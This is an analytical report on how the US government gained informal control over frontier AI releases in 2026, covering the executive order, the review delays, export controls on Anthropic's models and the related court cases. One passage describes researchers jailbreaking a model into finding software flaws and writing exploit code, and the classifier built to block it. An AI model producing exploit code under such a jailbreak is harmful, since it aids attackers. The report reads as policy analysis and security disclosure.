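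If the encryption controls failed because the software could be copied, a model that stays on its maker's servers is much easier to control, as Leicht says. If they failed because of lost sales and foreign rivals, controls on AI could fail too, because American companies have a lot to sell and Chinese developers offer alternatives. But the software industry fought the encryption rules for years, whereas the leading AI companies have so far mostly gone along with what officials ask, which favours Leicht's forecast.

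### Comparing the cases

Four features help explain why some controls held better than others: whether the technology needs scarce physical inputs, how many producers there are, how much commercial value is at stake when governments decide, and how easily others can copy it.

| Technology | Scarce physical inputs | Producers | Commercial value | Ease of copying | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
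| Atomic energy, from 1946 | Fissile material | The US government, then a few states | Low at first | Hard | Owned it, then licensed private reactors |
| Radio, 1917–20 | Large stations, but not small sets | A few big operators, many amateurs | High and rising | Fairly easy for small sets | Seized it, then returned it |
| Supercomputers | Advanced processors | Very few at first | Moderate | Hard, then easier | Limited exports, with rising thresholds |
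| Encryption software | None | Many, worldwide | Very high by the 1990s | Very easy | Limited exports, then mostly stopped |
| Printing in England | Presses and type | Many | High | Moderate | Licensed it until 1695 |
| Internet | Cables and exchanges | Many networks | High by 1995 | Easy, because the standards were public | Funded it, then privatised it |
| Personal computers | Chips | Many | Very high | Moderate | Limited some exports |
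| Civilian drones | Few | Many | Moderate | Easy | Regulated flights |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips, large data centres | Few | Very high | Hard to train, easy to copy once released | Still undecided |

The strictest lasting control appears in the first row, where inputs were scarce, producers were few, copying was hard and no company yet had a business to lose. Commercial value shifted control of atomic energy from ownership to licensing but did not end it. Where many producers could supply a valuable product, governments settled for limited rules or eventually withdrew.

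Frontier AI resembles atomic energy in its physical inputs. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, counts only three or four private organisations able to build the best models, and compares their land, buildings and power supplies to those of heavy industry. Chip controls also rely on AI's dependence on physical inputs. In commercial value, AI is much closer to encryption. Copying is a mixed case, because training a frontier model takes enormous resources but the finished model is a set of files. Once a company publishes those files, no one can withdraw them, as Just Security points out. A government able to inspect every large data centre might still be unable to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

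Vermeer's view is also conditional. He thinks policymakers can learn from nuclear governance if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he warns against repeating the encryption controls. The newest models could fit the first description while models a few years old fit the second.

### How far does the record support Leicht?

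The answer depends on which cases are studied. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already citing them in debates about AI. The works that Hatz reviews all draw on nuclear history, which is full of dramatic attempts at control. She defends comparing AI with nuclear technology, partly because it is useful to work out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But nuclear cases alone cannot show how often states take control of technologies in general.

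Leicht says that states have locked down "securitised powerful technology", but a more basic problem with his sample is that people mostly call a technology securitised after a state has taken control of it. A fairer test would begin with everything that officials of the time considered militarily important, whether or not a state then took control of it. That would include railways, the telegraph and aircraft. In the US, private companies built and ran most of these in peacetime, though Britain nationalised its telegraphs in 1870.

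The sample is also skewed because nearly all the examples here are American. Governments that faced no independent courts or business lobbies could go further. Romania's communist government, for example, made people register their typewriters with the police. The American cases are still the most relevant for predicting what the US government will do.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer accepts that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. Those calls don't settle whether states usually take control. Thierer opposes such control because he thinks it damages innovation, competition and free speech. His argument is about whether governments should take control, so someone could accept all of it and still expect them to try.

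States have usually sought some say over technologies with clear military uses, but that supports only a weak version of Leicht's premise. They have sometimes seized such a technology outright, most readily in wartime. They have kept strict control for decades only under conditions like those of atomic energy, and AI meets about half of those conditions. Licensed nuclear power is probably his best precedent, because a lockdown of AI would require companies to get the government's permission, as reactor operators have done since 1954, without requiring the government to own them. But AI models, unlike reactors, can be downloaded, and AI companies already have millions of customers, which the companies that wanted to build reactors in 1954 did not.

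## How did the US government gain a say over model releases without a licensing law?

Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to get a licence, as nuclear reactor operators must. Officials gained a say over model releases in the spring and summer of 2026 mostly by asking the companies, which agreed. An executive order then turned these requests into a procedure that is still officially optional.

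### Requests without a rule

The first known request concerned Anthropic's Mythos. By late April the company wanted to widen access beyond the 50 or so organisations in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* puts the planned total at roughly 120. The White House told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan.

Officials worried that the model would fall into the wrong hands. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many customers while supplying the government. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among those who thought the company had less capacity than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint" and adding that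 talks with the government about bringing in more organisations were continuing.

The worry about computing power had little to do with how dangerous Mythos was. The government was a customer as well as a supervisor, so it had an interest in limiting how many other users competed with it for computing power. The NSA was already using the model, and in early June a presidential memorandum directed the security agencies to make the best models widely available to their own staff.

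No law let officials stop Anthropic from widening access to its model. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, pointed out that the company could in theory have ignored them, and that their leverage was the threat of making a bad relationship worse. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were in a legal fight over it. Hashim accepted government involvement, because he thinks private companies should not decide alone who gets such capabilities, but he objected that officials were improvising, with no threshold for when to step in. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The White House's objection held only temporarily, and Anthropic had widened access by October.

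Meanwhile, officials were planning a more regular process. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some officials wanted the government to see new models before release but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Others wanted to go further. A dispute over how strict and how compulsory to make the testing delayed the executive order for weeks.

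### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it deals with defending government networks. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a procedure for new models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only has to be consulted.

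The procedure starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. The agencies also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself doesn't define the term, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised with Congress. The Director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold. He must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and CISA, but he doesn't need their agreement. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how close its model came to the threshold. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

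The rest of the procedure is optional for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the company's secrets. The two then jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that may use the model before its general release. The stated aim is to make critical infrastructure more secure.

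The order's 30 days run before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", although many accounts describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner release and the public one, so a model could spend 30 days with the government and several more weeks with selected companies before anyone else could use it. Leicht's figure of about four weeks of early access is right for the government's period but doesn't include the partners'.

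Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer restricts the government less than it seems to. As Just Security explains, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it, and the courts would soon have stopped him if he had tried. The disclaimer also applies only to Section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. A developer could not enforce the disclaimer in court either, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

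The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if big developers stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow or if reviewers had too little time to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about the best models would attract spies and thieves. These are reasonable concerns about the text of the order, although no big developer stayed out in June.

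### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6, its strongest family of models at the time, to everyone on 26 June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

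OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The company also gave reasons to think the danger was limited. In tests on the code of two web browsers, the largest model, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests could not capture every way people might use the model.

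About 20 organisations got access. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. Press reports said officials approved the partners, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

CAISI then tested the models while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune (2026), Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the process. On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had given the company the go-ahead, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it the next day. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July.

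| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the preview began |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order | |
| 12 June | Commerce applies export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 26 June | OpenAI begins the limited preview | 0 |
| 7 July | A source confirms the green light | 11 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | 13 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework | 36 |

No rule required OpenAI to wait those thirteen days. When the wait ended, the framework was not due for another three weeks. Even a finished framework that followed the order would not have covered the wait, because the government's 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, and they had it from the first day. The order gives officials no role between that point and the public launch, so OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without violating the order. It is unclear how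 the Commerce Department would have responded, but it had shown two weeks earlier how fast it could act.

The White House rejected this description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

The thirteen-day wait for GPT-5.6 was fairly long for an AI company. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts three months, the wait used up a seventh of it. Ball adds that the companies invest in data centres expecting customers all over the world, and that no one would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred firms on a government list.

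### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework by its deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. According to 高's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), more than ten companies sent representatives to the meeting, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish the document and meant to give details only to participating companies, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so everyone else had to rely on leaks.

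The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official explained the decision to withhold the framework by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. That reasoning applies much less to the framework, a good part of which seems to deal with procedure.

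Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on its contents. The framework covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters private. It does not clearly define the first two criteria. Officials from various parts of the government review each model for 30 days. During that time, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees may use it and keep detailed logs of who does. Open-weight models are exempt, although officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to them (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

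If these accounts are right, the framework covers a wider range of risks than the order. The order's test is hacking ability, whereas "national security risks" could include biology, surveillance or almost anything else that concerns officials.

A developer also wouldn't know whom to contact, because reportedly no single department or official is in charge. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick lead the work together. Some attendees of the August meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so it is unclear how complete the "finalised" framework was.

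The secrecy also affects competition. People in the industry told Semafor that companies not involved in the process may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported their argument that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers while leaving everyone else uninformed. Five Democratic senators had already asked for the criteria that officials use to assess models. Allied governments wanted to know whether any of them could count as trusted partners.

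None of this persuaded the White House to publish the framework for at least ten weeks. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

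### Is this licensing by another name?

Critics call the arrangement "de facto licensing", meaning that developers wait for the government's approval although no law requires it. Support for the phrase extends well beyond one party. Ball used a version of it when Trump signed the order, and by 26 June he thought events had proved him right. His main complaint, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), is that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval. As far as he can tell, even administration officials could not name the safety measures that would make them comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

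In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest case that the US now has a licensing regime in practice. He accepts that no single step created one, but argues that the steps add up to one because of the export controls on Anthropic. Companies that have watched a competitor lose its best product will see a threat behind even a polite request.

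Conner thinks a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he objects to one man making such decisions in secret. He imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He offers no evidence that anyone has planned this, and the example is a little lurid. Still, the public has no way to check whether this happens, since even the list of 20 organisations that first received GPT-5.6 was secret.

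The administration's account deserves more credit than these critics give it. OpenAI was working with officials on the GPT-5.6 launch before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. The companies also share some of the government's worries. Anthropic decided to hold Mythos back before any official is known to have asked. According to 高, it also favours compulsory testing and would let the government block high-risk models, so officials would not need to threaten it into accepting those powers.

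But OpenAI plainly did not want the delay, which Altman called "bad news". Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its compliance as voluntary, but OpenAI justified the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability". That makes sense only if OpenAI believed that launching without the government's agreement would eventually have made the model less widely available. The company was free to refuse, but it seems to have expected that refusing would hurt it more than a two-week delay.

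The word "licensing" is still slightly misleading. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, expect a reasoned decision and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and received no formal decision that it could appeal against. The arrangement had less legal force than licensing but made it harder for the company to plan. In the Yicai report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a "soft compliance system", which is a better name. She says the programme is nominally voluntary, but a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

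Thierer, the R Street scholar who opposes government control of AI, told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden. The charge of arbitrariness is easy to defend while the criteria are secret, but the burden is harder to judge from one thirteen-day delay.

### Have officials delayed models since August?

Leicht predicts that reviewers will slow releases rather than forbid them. GPT-5.6 only partly fits this prediction. Officials delayed the model and then allowed its release, but they made the request openly and took less than two weeks. The case also doesn't test the prediction, because Leicht wrote a month later and already knew about it.

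The reported framework makes the kind of delay Leicht describes easier. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the version they mean to sell. This is sensible, because reviewers will learn more from a finished model than from an early one. But reviewing a finished model holds up a product the company could be selling, whereas a company can keep working on an early version while the government tests it. Spreading the review across several offices adds to the risk of delay. If approval from every relevant part of the government becomes the norm, as Lutnick wants, companies will have to wait for the slowest office before releasing a model.

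Two important models have come out since. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was also public by early December. So officials forbade neither, as Leicht would have expected. We can't tell from the release dates alone whether they delayed either one. We would also need to know when the government first received each model and when its developer had meant to launch it.

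The GPT-5.6 delay was easy to measure because Altman announced, on the day, that he had planned an open launch. Developers now have less reason to be so frank, because they will need the same officials' goodwill for the next model and the order provides for nondisclosure terms during the review. Outsiders might not notice a delay of the sort Leicht describes. Developers could make his prediction testable by publishing, with each new model, the date they first gave it to the government.

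## What legal powers could bring a model or a company under government control?

Existing law lets the US government stop foreigners from using a model, require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers, and shut a company out of military contracts. It gives the president no general power to decide which Americans may use a model, and no easy way to take over a company. In the first half of 2026, officials used or threatened to use all three powers against Anthropic. The company fought its exclusion from military contracts in court. It obeyed the order on foreign users, and no judge has ruled on whether that order was lawful.

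### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to the security partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, the letter required a licence before Anthropic exported either model or gave any foreign person access to it, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

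The order did not cover American citizens or permanent residents, although people often describe it as a government ban on the models. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called this the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

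The letter did not explain the danger. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave older models the same tasks. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit code.

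If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, though the tests don't rule out that someone could have taken the method further. A senior administration official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's account is much more detailed than the administration's, but Anthropic also had the most to lose.

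On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. A second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to work on it again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Officials restored access to Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because they knew who would be using it.

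Fable 5 followed four days later, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required" for either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

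When it announced the return of the models, Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
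- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued earlier work, so the order did not cause all of it. But these promises apply to future models, even though the licence requirement lasted only eighteen days. Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on added ability, and the government might not have acted as it did if it had used the scale.

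### When does answering a prompt count as an export?

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. People can carry information abroad in their heads, so the regulations also restrict what companies show to foreigners in the United States. If a company in Texas gives an Indian engineer controlled chip designs, this counts as an export to India, known as a "deemed export", and the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the designs there.

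A deemed export requires a "release", in which the foreigner actually receives the technology or source code. This requirement is a problem for the order against Anthropic, because users of Fable 5 send prompts to a model running on Anthropic's servers and get text back. They never see the model's parameters, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, wrote that neither a brief look at an item nor potential access to technology is necessarily a release.

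Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, which might eventually let others copy much of what the model can do. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of this. But ordinary software poses a similar problem. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code, the version a computer runs, to the source code that people wrote, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it would justify limits on heavy use more readily than a ban on ordinary use abroad, such as a student in Toronto asking for help with an essay.

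The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to make a part that already needs an export licence. That would solve the problem of release, because the answer plainly reaches the user. But Commerce applied its order to the two models without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. An order limited to particular kinds of answer would have a stronger legal basis, and it would work much like the filters Anthropic already uses.

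### Commerce's two legal grounds

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, and they often come before a public rule. No earlier letter had restricted every foreigner in the world.

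Commerce cited two provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the Act, agencies are supposed to identify those technologies together and let the public comment. A confidential letter sent three days after a product launch is hard to reconcile with that process.

The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises technology companies, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for this concern. But whether the provision applies depends on the country and the user, and Commerce applied it to everyone from British hospitals to Anthropic's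 own engineers. The firm found no precedent for such a broad order.

BIS had also taken roughly the opposite view of remote access for years. In three advisory opinions, it told companies that letting someone use computing power or software over the internet was not an export if no software or technology was transferred. The opinions covered rented computing power (2009), foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's systems (2011), and software that customers run remotely (2014). All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. They don't bind a court, and an agency can change its position, but businesses had built their services around them. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

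Sanctions law would not have been easier to use. It can cover services as well as goods, and the Treasury already stops Americans from selling some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the main sanctions statute, and an AI model's answers may well qualify.

The government has a much stronger legal case for controlling exports of the parameters themselves, because sending those files abroad would hand over the whole working model. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control such exports in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A president could write a new one fairly quickly. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category in the regulations that BIS could use for models above a published threshold. Such a rule would help against theft and foreign hosting, but it would not cover people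 who only type questions into a chatbot.

### Why no court ruled on the order

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers said the case was also about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning or evidence, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

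The government can often avoid a ruling in this way. In an arms-export case, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal as moot after the State Department ended its policy of refusing the company's licence applications. The judges vacated the lower court's decision, so the dispute left no precedent. Courts can make an exception for short-lived actions that the government is likely to repeat, but Legion left the case without asking for one.

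A future challenger would also have fewer grounds to sue, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary law on suing federal agencies. A company has to show that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond the statute, which is much harder than showing that it acted unreasonably or gave poor reasons. Legion's argument about the meaning of "release" was probably strong enough to deserve a hearing, but it is untested, and an AI company that receives a similar letter will have to decide whether to risk criminal penalties by relying on it.

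CyberScoop quoted Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The government faced little trouble in court over the episode and gained a good deal from it, which is a reason to expect officials to try it again.

### What the arms-export rules would add

Leicht also tells readers to study the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department uses them to control weapons and related information, and they covered most encryption until 1996. Their legal basis is the Arms Export Control Act, which authorises the president "to control the import and export of defense articles and defense services" (quoted in Contreras, *Memorandum Opinion*).

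ITAR would be a stronger tool than the letter to Anthropic in three ways. Once an item is on the US munitions list, exporters generally need a licence for every destination, and the government will almost always refuse one for China. Companies that make listed items must register with the State Department even if they never export. And the Act bars courts from reviewing a decision to list an item. ITAR also covers services, so helping a foreigner to use a listed weapon can require approval even if no technology changes hands. The State Department might therefore avoid the argument over whether a prompt releases anything.

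A president could therefore use ITAR to list models with strong hacking abilities, which would make their developers operate much more like arms manufacturers. Foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the AI workforce, would need authorisation to work on these models, and foreign customers would need it to use them. But ITAR doesn't generally stop an American company from selling a listed item to another American. It also fits general-purpose products badly, because a model that can find a flaw in a power station's software can also draft contracts, and listing it would put a lot of harmless foreign business under weapons rules.

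### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 can force companies to act, whereas export rules only restrict what they do. The act lets the president require a company to accept government contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he can't otherwise meet the military's needs without serious disruption.

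Advanced chips might meet that test. An order directing chips or data-centre capacity to particular developers would give the president substantial influence over who can build the next frontier model, even without a law that licenses training. The government can also use the Act to collect information. President Biden's 2023 order used it to require developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

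In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

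He never tried the second option, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of blocking the answers. An order to drop the limits would not have required Anthropic to change its product, which helps the government's case. But Commerce's rules under the Act generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic would have argued that its usage limits were such terms. An order to retrain a model without its built-in refusals would be even harder to defend, because the company would have to make something it doesn't sell.

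The Act doesn't let a president ban a model because he thinks it is dangerous. But the government could use the Act to get close to a ban, by taking so much of a developer's computing power that little remained for anyone else. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so Congress has a regular chance to narrow them.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

On 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic relies on large cloud companies for computing power and many of its sales. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement could have destroyed the company.

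The formal designation in early March was much narrower. It kept Anthropic's products out of the Pentagon's sensitive systems and out of contractors' work on them. Hegseth used two statutes meant to protect government systems from sabotage. Lawfare noted that no American company was previously known to have been designated under either. Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

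In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, in which it claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. The company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The Pentagon also undermined its own case on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when his under secretary emailed Anthropic about the disputed contract to say that "we are very close here".

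Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the government had misused the older of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will subvert a system. MeriTalk reported that she permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

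The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it had refused to pause the designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

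The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 Act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. The majority gave these words their plainest meanings, reading "manipulate" as operate or control skilfully and "deny" as refuse. On that reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds unreasonable.

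CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, which have an obvious interest in keeping control of their contracts. The worry is still well founded, because software companies routinely restrict how customers may use their products, and the ruling gives the Pentagon a way to punish a company that won't drop its restrictions.

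The two courts interpreted different statutes, so both could be right about the wording, but their views of the Constitution are harder to reconcile. Lin found a clear violation, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 Act or the Constitution (quoted in Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but not from contractors' unrelated business.

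On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

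### Limits in the Constitution

The leading case on seizing companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do this without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson added what became the standard test, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

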